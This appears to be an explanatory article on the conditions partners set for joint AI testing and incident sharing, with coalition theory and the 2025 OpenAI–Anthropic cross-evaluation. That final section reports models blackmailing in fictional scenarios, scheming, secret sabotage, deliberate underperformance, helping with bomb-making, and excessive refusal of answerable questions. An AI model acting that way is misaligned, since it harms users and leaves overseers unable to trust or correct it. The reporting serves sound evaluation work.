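# Conditional participation in joint AI testing, red-teaming and incident sharing

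## What joint AI testing and incident-sharing involve, and why partners set conditions

Joint AI testing means that organisations examine advanced AI systems together, and incident sharing means that they tell one another what has gone wrong with those systems. Three kinds of partner take part. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build the systems. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test them on behalf of governments. Independent evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) specialise in measuring what AI models can do and how they behave.

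Most of this cooperation is voluntary, though the law has begun to require some of it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 requires large developers to retain an outside auditor every year. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry non-profit whose members are large AI developers, says developers invite outside assessments because they can confirm a safety claim, bring an independent method and add expertise.

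When participation is voluntary, each partner can set conditions, or limits on how it takes part. A developer may offer only released models, an evaluator may withhold its test questions, and a government may keep anything related to weapons to itself. One partner's narrow conditions can end up applying to everyone.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and incident sharing

An evaluation is a set of tests that measures a model's abilities or conduct, and it is joint when two or more organisations design or run it together. For example, a developer and a government institute might put the same 200 chemistry questions to an unreleased model and compare the scores. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses "collaboration" only for shared work of this sort, and "coordination" for cases where parties declare a common goal but pursue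 it separately. In a looser form of joint evaluation, OpenAI describes giving outside teams early versions of GPT-5 so that each could apply its own methods, on subjects from cyberattack to laboratory planning.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. For example, a virologist might spend a week trying to get a chatbot to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, which it should refuse to do. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes work with outside specialists of this kind. A fixed set of test questions produces a score that others can compare, but red-teaming looks for failures that such questions don't cover, so its value depends heavily on the tester's skill and freedom.

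*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) defines incident sharing as the disclosure of safety incidents and near misses between AI companies. For example, a developer that discovers a fraud gang has found wording that gets past its model's refusals might send that wording to two competitors before the gang tries it on their models.

### How sharing differs from reporting and response

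The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Suppose an intruder steals an engineer's password and reaches an unreleased model. Incident response starts immediately. The developer's technical, legal and security teams shut the intruder out, limit the damage and restore normal operation, with help from forensic consultants or government agencies if the case is serious. Incident reporting follows within a set period, when the developer formally notifies a designated authority, usually because a law or an order requires it. Information goes only from the company to the regulator.

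Information sharing needs no triggering event and has no end date. Developers, researchers, governments and civil society groups exchange findings, often before any incident, and the intruder's method is one of many things they might share. The Forum's six member companies have had a voluntary agreement of this type since March 2025. The Forum has been less definite about which way information flows in incident response. It wrote in its brief of 12 May 2026 that the direction depends on context, but in its slides for a workshop two days later at NIST, the US standards agency, it described information flowing in two or more directions.

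The distinction affects the conditions partners set because companies fear different things from each activity. Many near misses fall below the threshold for formal reporting, so companies are most likely to disclose them through voluntary channels. But the Forum warns that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if joining a sharing group can itself create a duty to report. The Forum has a stake in this argument because its members would carry those duties. Still, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which favours disclosure mandates, describes much the same behaviour in cyber insurance, where companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

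### What each partner can lose

Developers own what the other partners want to examine, and their obvious worry is losing trade secrets. An outside tester may learn how a company trains its models or organises its research. Charnock and colleagues note that testers can also pick up a sense of how a company's engineers approach security problems, which can't be redacted from memory. Visitors may also overhear confidential information. How serious these risks are is a matter of judgement. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues for wider access and rates leaks as unlikely, but acknowledges that testers with enough access could cause them.

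A written finding can also be used as evidence in court. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's forensic report on a breach of its systems, and a developer that invites outside testers runs the same risk with every document the testers write. Disclosing a danger before a fix exists is even more awkward. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) asked what would protect a company, an evaluator or a government body that did so, and left the question open. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also lists existing contracts, along with liability and competition law, as barriers to sharing.

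Developers might also be embarrassed if an evaluator finds that a monitoring system missed unauthorised activity after they had assured the public that it worked. Charnock and colleagues think developers must largely accept this, since assessments are meant to reveal such failures. But they consider it unfair that, as long as assessments are voluntary, companies that agree to them take on legal and reputational risk that other companies avoid.

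Competition law is another concern, because rivals who make agreements can look like a cartel. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors whatever the motive, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets and, ordinarily, restrict output. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks that red-teaming a rival's model or exchanging incident reports would probably survive a challenge. An agreement to pause development together is far riskier, since it restricts output. The danger in ordinary safety work is that companies may share more than technical material, such as a planned release date, a pricing plan, or an unreleased model from which a competitor could infer commercial plans.

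Uncertainty about competition law still deters companies, and Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance in 2024. Partners can remove much of the legal risk with a clause that bars them from sharing prices and release dates. Competition law is therefore a rather poor reason to avoid joint testing altogether, though it does justify a narrow condition of this kind.

An evaluator's main asset is its tests. If the questions leak into a model's training data, the model can score well because it has already seen the answers, and the test no longer measures ability. Some questions are themselves hazardous, because a good test of weapons knowledge includes some of that knowledge. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default. According to UK AISI's summary, however, the Canadian institute would withhold sensitive details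 such as weapons-related and cyber test sets and methods of breaking a model's safeguards.

Evaluators can also lose their independence, mainly through their need for access. Developers decide who gets access, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, so evaluators have reason to stay on good terms with them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the terms of an assessment can steer evaluators towards fast numerical tests and away from slower study of how people and institutions use a system. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free access and usage credit from companies. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this in a note on independence, but readers can't tell from the note whether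 the approval process changed the text.

States have official secrets to protect. To judge how far a model could help someone attack a country's power grid, testers may need detailed knowledge of the grid, and Bucknall and colleagues expect many governments to balk at giving that to a rival. Techniques for getting the best performance from a model are also sensitive, because a rival can use them to improve its own systems. Shared software might also contain a backdoor.

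A state can also give up some freedom to act. World trade rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones, so a government that helps write a common testing standard may later find it harder to keep its own rules. Bucknall and colleagues note that both states and companies have used standard-setting to serve their own interests, but regard outright misuse as the exception.

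Developers' concerns can also limit what allied governments tell each other. Institutes often hold results from pre-deployment testing, which outsiders carry out before a model's public release. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that passing those results to other countries' institutes before release could damage relations with the developers, who would fear a leak to competitors.

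### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

The terms of an arrangement depend on the answers to six questions. The wider the answers, the more the arrangement requires of the partner whose models, tests or secrets are at stake.

| Question | A narrow answer | A wide answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Released models, on one named risk | Unreleased and internal models, and the safeguards around them |
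| Who takes part? | Two companies that choose each other | Any developer or evaluator that meets published criteria |
| What access do they get? | Questions and answers through a remote connection | Model internals, company records and interviews with staff |
| Who keeps the data? | The owner alone; testers delete everything | Testers keep their notes and transcripts for later checks |
| Who sees the results? | The developer | The public, in a detailed report |
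| How can a member leave? | At any moment, blocking findings not yet published | After notice, with findings to date still due for publication |

Testers have "black-box" access when they can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, and "white-box" access when they can inspect its internal workings. "Grey-box" access gives a partial view of those workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs and company documents. Outsiders often get only black-box access. METR got somewhat better terms for GPT-5.6 Sol. It accessed the model remotely, but it also received a version without the usual safeguards and could read the raw chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before its answer.

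Charnock and colleagues list two options between disclosing nothing and releasing a detailed report: stating only that an assessment took place, and releasing a summary of the results. Different audiences can also get different versions. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop favoured sharing general lessons broadly and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies.

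Partners trade conditions against each other, so the conditions should be judged together. A ban on taking copies off the premises, for example, may persuade a developer to show testers more on site. The strictest version is non-retention, a promise to keep none of the other side's data after a test, but an evaluator without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over an evaluator's records damages the credibility of the whole assessment, and they mention holding notes in escrow as one way to limit what leaves the premises.

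### Conditions that protect and conditions that empty the exercise

A condition protects a real interest when it withholds a particular secret but still lets the finding be shared. For example, a developer might ask an evaluator to test whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent, and require the published report to omit the prompts that worked. Readers would still learn, say, that the model gave usable help in nine of sixty attempts. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, sets this kind of limit by allowing the aircraft to carry only certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

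If a developer let an evaluator run only tests the model had already passed, and reserved the right to block publication, the evaluator could publish only favorable results or nothing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) records a concern that red-teaming sometimes works more as performance than as a way to reduce risk, and terms like these would guarantee that outcome.

The wording of a contract often does not settle which sort of condition it contains. A developer with the right to approve a report before publication could use it to remove a password or a conclusion. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer redact sensitive facts, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They would also have the evaluator, who keeps editorial control, state whether any redaction is material to the report's conclusions. This second requirement probably matters more, since outsiders can read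 an evaluator's statement but cannot inspect a developer's motives.

Exit clauses are harder to judge. A clause that lets a developer withdraw before publication allows it to suppress bad news, and Charnock and colleagues want guarantees that developers cannot block publication of evaluators' findings. They still discuss such clauses as an option, because some developers might otherwise refuse to take part. A developer that withdraws has still learned about its system's weaknesses and can fix them, so the exercise may make the system safer even if it gives the public no assurance. Under one version of the clause, the purpose and dates of the engagement stay public even when the findings do not, so people can at least ask the developer what the evaluator found.

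## How one reluctant member can limit a whole coalition

Treaty negotiators faced this problem decades before AI developers did, and most of the theory comes from their field. In a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal set out the law of the least ambitious programme. It applies when an agreement needs the consent of every significant party and the parties judge it purely on its merits, without trading it against anything else. Underdal wrote that in such cases "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

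### What the law assumes

In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz (2006) trace the law to three assumptions. The first is that decisions need unanimity, so an agreement applies only to states that accept it. The second is that governments act rationally, meaning they compare the expected consequences of each option. The third is that each government cares only about its own costs and benefits.

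Suppose five developers are negotiating a common testing protocol. Four would open their unreleased models to one another, but the fifth will open only released ones. If the protocol needs all five signatures, and the four would rather have a weak protocol than none, the fifth can limit testing to released models by refusing to sign anything broader.

Underdal accepted that arguments, political pressure or side-payments (compensation for agreeing) can move a reluctant party. In 1998 he added that only "pivotal" parties, the ones an agreement can't do without, hold a real veto. Even a superpower may not be pivotal, as when the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force although the United States had repudiated it.

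Whether a coalition needs a reluctant developer's cooperation depends on what the coalition wants to do. Two companies can test each other's models while a third stays out, but they can't keep an attack method secret if the third knows it and plans to publish it.

### Where the law breaks down

Some organisations vote by majority, so a reluctant member can be outvoted. In the late 1980s, European talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled under unanimity, and a switch to majority voting helped produce an ambitious standard. But organisations do not always follow their formal voting rules. In the data on environmental agreements that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus accounts for 47% of the decision rules on paper and 79% of those that members use in practice. A testing coalition that writes majority voting into its charter may still end up deciding by consensus.

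The outcome also depends on what happens if talks fail. Underdal's law assumes that each party then goes its own way, which suits the least enthusiastic one. If an existing arrangement continues instead, whoever likes that arrangement most has the advantage. For example, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the economic sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in force, any permanent member could veto lifting them.

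The same logic applies to renewal clauses. If an incident-sharing agreement expires every year, its most reluctant member can demand weaker terms at each renewal. The keenest member can block any weakening if the agreement instead continues until all members agree to change it. But this protection is weak when members can leave fairly easily, as companies usually can in a voluntary arrangement.

Even the order of voting can affect which protocol a coalition adopts. Suppose Ana wants a strict protocol and Ben a mild one, but both prefer either protocol to nothing. If they vote on the strict protocol first, Ben can veto it, knowing that Ana will then accept the mild one. Ana can do the same if they vote on the mild protocol first, since Ben will then accept the strict one.

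A reluctant party may also give way when it loses its allies. In the 1980s, the UK was the least ambitious country in European negotiations on pollution from large power plants and factories. Other governments compensated the countries that had sided with the UK, which was left isolated and eventually made concessions. The UK could still have vetoed an agreement because the decision required unanimity, but using the veto alone had become unattractive.

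### Whether a larger coalition has to be a shallower one

If one reluctant member weakens the terms, a smaller coalition might achieve more. This argument depends on a treaty's depth, which *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines as how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The paper responds to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties even though nobody punishes violations. It compares judging cooperation by compliance to judging a school orchestra by its mistakes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still play without errors if it chooses easier pieces, and states can keep a perfect record by signing treaties that require very little.

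Deeper agreements are harder to sustain because members gain more by cheating on them. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. A cut of 5% holds if each country would answer cheating with two periods of higher tariffs. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. By the same reasoning, if no developer has broken a testing agreement, developers may be acting in good faith, or the agreement may just demand very little.

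*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three scholars, argues that organisations that start small tend to end up with deeper cooperation than those that start large. For example, eleven countries around a lake might set a single pollution limit by majority vote. If they are ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, the sixth country's preferred limit wins. If only the first five form the agreement, the third country's stricter limit wins.

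Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objects that this result depends on giving every member the same limit. If limits can differ, a reluctant country that pollutes heavily can accept a looser limit that still reduces its pollution, and the clean countries have no reason to loosen their own strict limits.

He illustrates this with five countries. Without a treaty, four of them emit one unit of pollution each and the fifth emits two, for a total of six. A treaty among all five, with a separate limit for each, cuts the total to about 2.2 units. A treaty that leaves out the fifth country cuts it only to about 3.5, because the fifth country still emits two units and the other four together emit more than they would under the wider treaty.

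Gilligan acknowledges a weakness in his result. The fifth country would be better off outside the treaty, where it would benefit from the others' cuts without having to make its own. It signs because the model requires every invited country to accept, so a refusal means no treaty for the time being. Real coalitions often go ahead without a country that refuses, and that country can then be better off staying out.

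AI testing agreements can also set separate or identical terms for their members. Developers can easily give outsiders different amounts of access to their models, so a cautious developer need not hold back a generous one. But an agreement to keep a vulnerability secret until everyone has fixed it only works if every member complies, because a member that publishes early ends the secrecy for all. Arguments for a small, committed membership are stronger for obligations that every member must meet.

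*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, raises the possibility that an organisation founded without a trade-off between deepening and widening develops one later, as new members join and consensus becomes harder. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) use a mathematical model and find a related trade-off between agreements that are narrow, deep and long-lived and ones that are broad, shallow and short-lived. However, a coalition in their model can also start small and grow large.

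### Agreements that have to enforce themselves

No world court can force a country to sign a treaty, and few bodies can force it to comply. Barrett (1994) therefore studied "self-enforcing" environmental agreements, which countries join and keep only because doing so serves their interests. In both models he used, such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, uses a simple model to show how one country's withdrawal can end a coalition. Suppose each country that takes part in a clean-up pays 2.5, and its effort gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. With three participants, each receives 3 and pays 2.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If one quit, the other two would each receive 2 and pay 2.5, so they would stop as well and the quitter would get nothing. All three therefore have a reason to stay.

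With a fourth participant, each comes out 1.5 ahead, but if one quits, the remaining three still come out 0.5 ahead and carry on. The quitter then receives 3 without contributing, which is better than 1.5, so it leaves. This remains true however many countries stand to benefit. If 200 countries took part, each would be 197.5 ahead, but only three would have a reason to stay. If one quits, the remaining countries can't credibly threaten to abandon the clean-up, because that would hurt them too.

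Barrett concludes that nearly all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) gives figures for a version of his model in which rich countries pay poorer ones to conserve species. In one case, full cooperation among twenty donors would add about 1,823 units of benefit, but no more than three donors could sustain full cooperation. In another, up to 71 donors could sustain it, but the gain for twenty donors would be 0.02 units.

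The result is less general than it appears from these numbers. Karp and Simon (2012) argue that earlier researchers reached it by relying on particular mathematical examples, and they identify conditions under which large coalitions hold together even when the gains are large. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, points out that the standard model can't explain treaties with very high participation, such as the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barrett himself notes that the Protocol restricts trade between members and non-members, which makes staying out expensive.

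Companies also differ from countries because they can enforce contracts in court, provided that cooperation between them is legal. Barrett therefore warns against applying his results to companies directly. Contracts mostly solve the problem of AI developers breaking their promises to partners, but they don't bind a developer that never signs. Such a developer may still benefit when members find and fix flaws in software that everyone uses.

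### A worked example with five developers

A numerical example makes the arguments about depth and breadth easier to compare. Suppose five developers, A to E, plan to test one another's unreleased models. Depth is the number of weeks a year that each developer opens its models to each of the others. A will accept at most 9 weeks, B 8, C 7, D 6 and E only 2.

The value of the arrangement is the total weeks of testing. A's tests of B's models and B's tests of A's models count separately, so five members form 20 ordered pairs (5 × 4) and four members form 12 (4 × 3). With n members and a common depth of d weeks, the total is n × (n − 1) × d.

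| Arrangement | Ordered pairs | Weeks for each pair | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five on the same terms | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| A, B, C and D | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| A and B | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| All five at 2 weeks, with A to D going up to 6 among themselves | 20 | 2 for pairs that include E, 6 for the rest | 88 |

On common terms, including E lowers the coalition's total by 32 weeks. E's membership adds eight pairs at 2 weeks each, a gain of 16 weeks, but it cuts the other twelve pairs from 6 weeks to 2, a loss of 48. With E excluded, dropping D as well would lower the total by 30 weeks, because the six remaining pairs would gain a week each but the coalition would lose six pairs, which total 36 weeks.

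Tiered membership gives the best result. It sets a common minimum for all members and adds deeper duties for those that accept more. The five members share a floor of 2 weeks per pair, for a total of 40 weeks, and A to D add 4 weeks for each of their twelve pairs, for another 48. E's participation therefore adds 16 weeks to what A to D would have done without it. This is a small example of Gilligan's point about separate limits.

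These totals count every week of testing as equally useful. If E had by far the most dangerous model, a week testing it might be worth ten weeks testing any other member's, and leaving E out would look much worse.

### When one absence cancels the benefit

For some benefits, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described these as "weakest-link" goods. He gave the example of a low-lying island where each resident builds a section of the sea wall. The lowest section determines how much water gets in, so raising only the other sections doesn't reduce the flooding.

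Suppose the five developers want to stop anyone from using their models to make a nerve agent. If A to D build strong safeguards and E builds none, an attacker will use E's model. For a pure weakest-link good, a coalition without E therefore achieves nothing, and the 72 in the table becomes zero. An upper tier in which A to D strengthen their safeguards further adds nothing to the common floor, because E's model remains the easiest to misuse.

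E is now what Underdal calls pivotal. It has a great deal of power because the other four are better off accepting almost any terms it sets than going ahead without it.

Few real cases fit the weakest-link case exactly. A poisoner may not know which model is weakest, or may have access to only one. Joint testing is probably closer to the additive case, since a flaw that A finds in B's model is worth fixing whatever E does. Keeping a dangerous technique out of circulation is closer to the weakest-link case. A coalition that does both may need E only for keeping techniques out of circulation, and could set separate membership terms for each task.

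### When the reluctant member is bluffing

The others know only what E tells them about its limit. Suppose E says its limit is 2 weeks but would accept 5. A common agreement at 5 weeks would produce 100 weeks of testing, so the coalition loses 60 weeks of testing because E understated its limit. E has a motive to do this, because the others adjust and it opens its models for fewer weeks.

A to D can respond by threatening to leave E out. If every member must have the same terms, the threat is believable, because A to D get 72 weeks without E and only 40 with it. E can see this too, so if it values membership enough to give up 5 weeks, it will admit that it can.

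An open lowest tier weakens the threat of exclusion, because E can always join at 2 weeks instead of having to choose between 5 weeks and being left out. A to D would also hurt themselves by excluding E, since they get 88 weeks with E in the lowest tier and 72 without it. E can therefore stick to its claim and expect the others to let it in.

How firm the others should be depends on how likely they think it is that E is bluffing. Suppose they admit E only if it agrees to 5 weeks. If E is bluffing and gives way, all five share 5 weeks and A to D add a sixth among themselves, for a total of 112. If E isn't bluffing, it stays out and the total is 72. Letting E in at 2 weeks guarantees a total of 88.

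If p is the probability that E is bluffing, then with tiers, insisting is better on average when 112p + 72(1 − p) exceeds 88, that is, when p is above 40%. When all members must have the same terms, insisting is always better, because even its worse outcome, 72, is higher than 40. Tiers therefore protect the coalition if E is honest, but they also give E a reason to bluff.

A coalition can recover some of this leverage without abolishing the lowest tier. It could let members stay there for only a year, or share the most useful findings only with members that accept 5 weeks. Both methods work only if E wants something that the upper tier can withhold. In the weakest-link case, excluding E destroys the benefit for everyone, so the coalition has no such leverage unless it can offer or threaten something else.

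### When each member waits for the others

In the example above, each developer had a fixed limit, but willingness to join often depends on who else has joined. A developer may worry that rivals will use the time it spends on testing to get ahead, or that it alone will publish embarrassing findings. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this sort of behaviour using "thresholds", where a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. His best-known example was a crowd deciding whether to riot.

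Suppose five developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, where a threshold is the number of other members a developer needs before it will join. The first joins without needing any others. The second then has the one member it needs and joins, which gives the third the two it needs. The fourth and fifth follow in the same way, so all five join.

Suppose one number changes, so that the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first developer still joins, but the others each need at least two members and see only one, so the process stops. This group is barely more reluctant than the first, yet only one developer joins instead of five. An observer who saw a single signature might wrongly conclude that the other four had no interest in joint testing.

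A minimum participation clause can restart the process. Suppose the agreement binds its signatories only once three have signed. The two developers with a threshold of 2 can now sign safely, because the agreement will bind them only if at least two others have also signed. With the first developer, that makes three signatories, so the agreement takes effect. The fourth developer then joins because there are three members, which brings the total to four, so the fifth joins too.

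If the clause let the agreement take effect at two signatures, a developer with a threshold of 2 could be bound alongside only one other, so it wouldn't sign. Requiring all five signatures would reassure everyone, but it would also give each developer a veto, and Underdal's law would apply again. Three is the smallest number that works here, and organisers can find such a number only if developers are reasonably honest about what they are waiting for.

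The clause helps developers that want to join but are afraid of going first. It does less to prevent free-riding. Gilligan notes that a country may hope others will supply enough ratifications to bring a treaty into force, so it can enjoy the benefits without signing. If too many countries try this, the treaty fails and they regret it. He therefore treats the required number of ratifications as part of the bargain, although his own model leaves out how that number is chosen.

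### Four ways to deal with a reluctant member

A coalition with a reluctant member can relax its terms, go ahead without that member, create tiers of participation, or change what the member gets by staying out (its outside option).

**Lowering the terms** makes most sense for weakest-link goods, where a modest effort by everyone achieves more than a large effort by most. It also suits tasks that need uniformity, such as agreeing on a format for incident reports. The drawback is that members commit to less. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* compared treaties on plant pests and found that the worldwide convention, which then had 81 signatories, was weaker than the regional agreements. Lower terms also reward members that exaggerate their reluctance, and if changing the agreement requires unanimity, any member that likes the lower terms can block later attempts to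 raise them.

**Going ahead without the member** works when that member isn't pivotal. *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* (Victor, 2006) recommends this approach for climate agreements, with membership limited to the countries that matter most. Six countries founded the European Community this way, while others were unwilling to integrate so closely. The smaller group can act sooner and ask more of its members, but it gets no access to the absent member's models and may give that member free benefits. If the absent developer also has the most dangerous system, a deep agreement among the rest may leave the largest risk unaddressed.

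When members' duties can differ, dividing the coalition into tiers avoids much of the loss caused by one member's reluctance. The reluctant member stays in contact with the others and may accept more once it has seen how its secrets are handled. But if members of the lowest tier receive everything the highest tier produces, they have little reason to move up and accept deeper duties, and members of the highest tier may question why they do the extra work. Tiers within one agreement also differ from a rival agreement for the less willing. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes research in which Barrett's pessimistic result still holds when many players divide into two separate coalitions.

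**Changing the outside option** addresses the cause of the problem, because it can raise how much a reluctant member will accept. If E's honest limit rose from 2 weeks to 5, the total would rise from 40 to 100 under common terms and from 88 to 112 under tiers. The coalition can make joining more attractive, for example by paying for the staff who supervise visiting testers, or make staying out less attractive, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade restrictions. Governments have the strongest tools, since they can require by law what a company declined to do voluntarily. A developer that must hire an outside auditor anyway, as large developers must under the Illinois law, gives up less by agreeing to joint tests.

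Penalties for staying out work only if the reluctant member expects the others to impose them. This is the central condition of Barrett's theory, and it applies to companies as much as to countries. Suppose four developers warn a fifth, E, that they will stop sending it details of new attacks unless it opens its models to joint testing. If an attack on E would also expose their own customers, they will probably send the details anyway, and E has no reason to change its mind.

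## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In an agreement between two companies, neither can outvote the other, so the more cautious one sets the limit on each question. OpenAI and Anthropic, direct competitors, tried such an arrangement in June and early July 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on 27 August 2025. In 2026 they discussed a more formal version, with lawyers and a contract, but neither appears to have announced a signed agreement.

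### What each company tested in 2025

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, in which it tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are "reasoning models", which work through a problem in text before they answer. OpenAI (2025) describes the other half, in which it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

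All six models were already on sale. The companies tested them through an API, which lets software send requests to a model and collect the replies, rather than through products such as ChatGPT, which can add further instructions and safety filters. Both companies relaxed some of the API's filters because they would have blocked test questions on dangerous subjects. The models were still trained to refuse harmful requests.

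Each company chose from tests it already used internally. Anthropic looked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to evade oversight. OpenAI tested whether the Claude models prioritized their instructions correctly and resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, and whether they made up facts or schemed (deceived people to reach a goal). The companies exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings.

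### What they found

Anthropic found no severely misaligned model from either company, but every model did something worrying in the simulated tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 most readily helped simulated users cause serious harm, for example by making bombs or planning terrorist attacks. Claude Opus 4 helped with some of the same things but resisted more, and Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Only o3 avoided problems with sycophancy. Bowman and colleagues rate o4-mini inconsistently. Their summary rates it as highly as o3, but they later group it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

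In one set of fictional scenarios where models could blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with Claude's.

OpenAI ran 13 simulated tasks that pressured models to deceive, repeating each task 100 times. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and the two companies' models hardly differed overall. In 2026 the Indian newspaper Mint wrote that the exercise had found Anthropic's models more likely to deceive testers, a stronger claim than OpenAI's overall result supports.

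The companies' models differed most on questions they were likely to get wrong. OpenAI asked them for facts about real people and for short factual answers, with web browsing turned off. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, and so gave few false answers. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also more false ones. Both Claude models declined about a third of history questions, but Opus 4 declined 62% of music questions and Sonnet 4 declined 81%.

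On the short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. Suppose the ratio is one to one and each model gets 100 questions. A cautious model that declines 70 gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while a bolder model that declines 10 gets 45 right and 45 wrong. The bolder model is more useful if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, as it might in a hospital, the cautious model does less damage, and a model that declined every question would do even less.

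OpenAI and Anthropic each found the other's models too ready to refuse, but on different kinds of questions. OpenAI mostly counted refusals to guess. It prefers a refusal to a false answer, but thinks Claude refused often enough to limit its usefulness. Anthropic counted refusals of requests that carried little risk, and found that o3 refused unnecessarily in about 4% of conversations and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%.

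### How the terms shaped the results

Both companies warn against treating the results as a like-for-like comparison. One reason is that developers tend to build tests around faults they have already seen in their own models. Such tests probably make the other company's models look better than they are. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that OpenAI's red-teamers had written while attacking the company's own models. Claude did slightly better than o3, as OpenAI had expected given where the prompts came from. Anthropic likewise designed its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known problems in mind.

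Unfamiliar testing software can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic had built its main testing software for Claude, and gave OpenAI's models their tools through plain text instead of OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations. In a separate test of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's models, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their own software, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

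On a test of resistance to misuse, OpenAI's automatic grader marked some safe replies as failures, and did so more often for Claude. After reading a large selection of these replies, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the small gap between Claude and OpenAI's own reasoning models.

Nobody measured how large these effects were, so readers can't correct for them. The results are more reliable as evidence that a model sometimes behaves a certain way than as a ranking of the two companies. Anthropic recommends reading its blackmail results this way.

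Access was also uneven. OpenAI's report quotes passages of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, but Anthropic couldn't run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. This was more a choice than a technical barrier, because OpenAI has let several other outside testers read its models' reasoning directly, which helped them detect models that were underperforming on purpose.

Testing only released models was probably the exercise's biggest limitation. No finding could delay a launch, because customers were already using every model. Bowman and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, since major surprises are less likely in a model that has been in public use for some time. But the exercise did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August, after the tests and before the reports came out. OpenAI said that GPT-5 had improved on several of the faults Anthropic found, but the exercise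 provided no independent check of that claim.

Both companies said they had learned from the exercise. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and wanted more standard software for future rounds. But Anthropic expects such exercises to remain a small part of its work, because they take a lot of organising and often require expertise in models it doesn't know well. It thinks it can reach more developers by publishing its tests for anyone to use.

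### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access

On 1 August 2025, after the tests but before publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic objected to OpenAI's engineers using Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI replied that it had used its access for standard benchmarking and safety work.

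Both companies treated the dispute as separate from the joint tests. Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety evaluations, and the two reports came out less than four weeks later. But the testing had already finished, so the dispute did not show whether joint tests could continue through such a disagreement.

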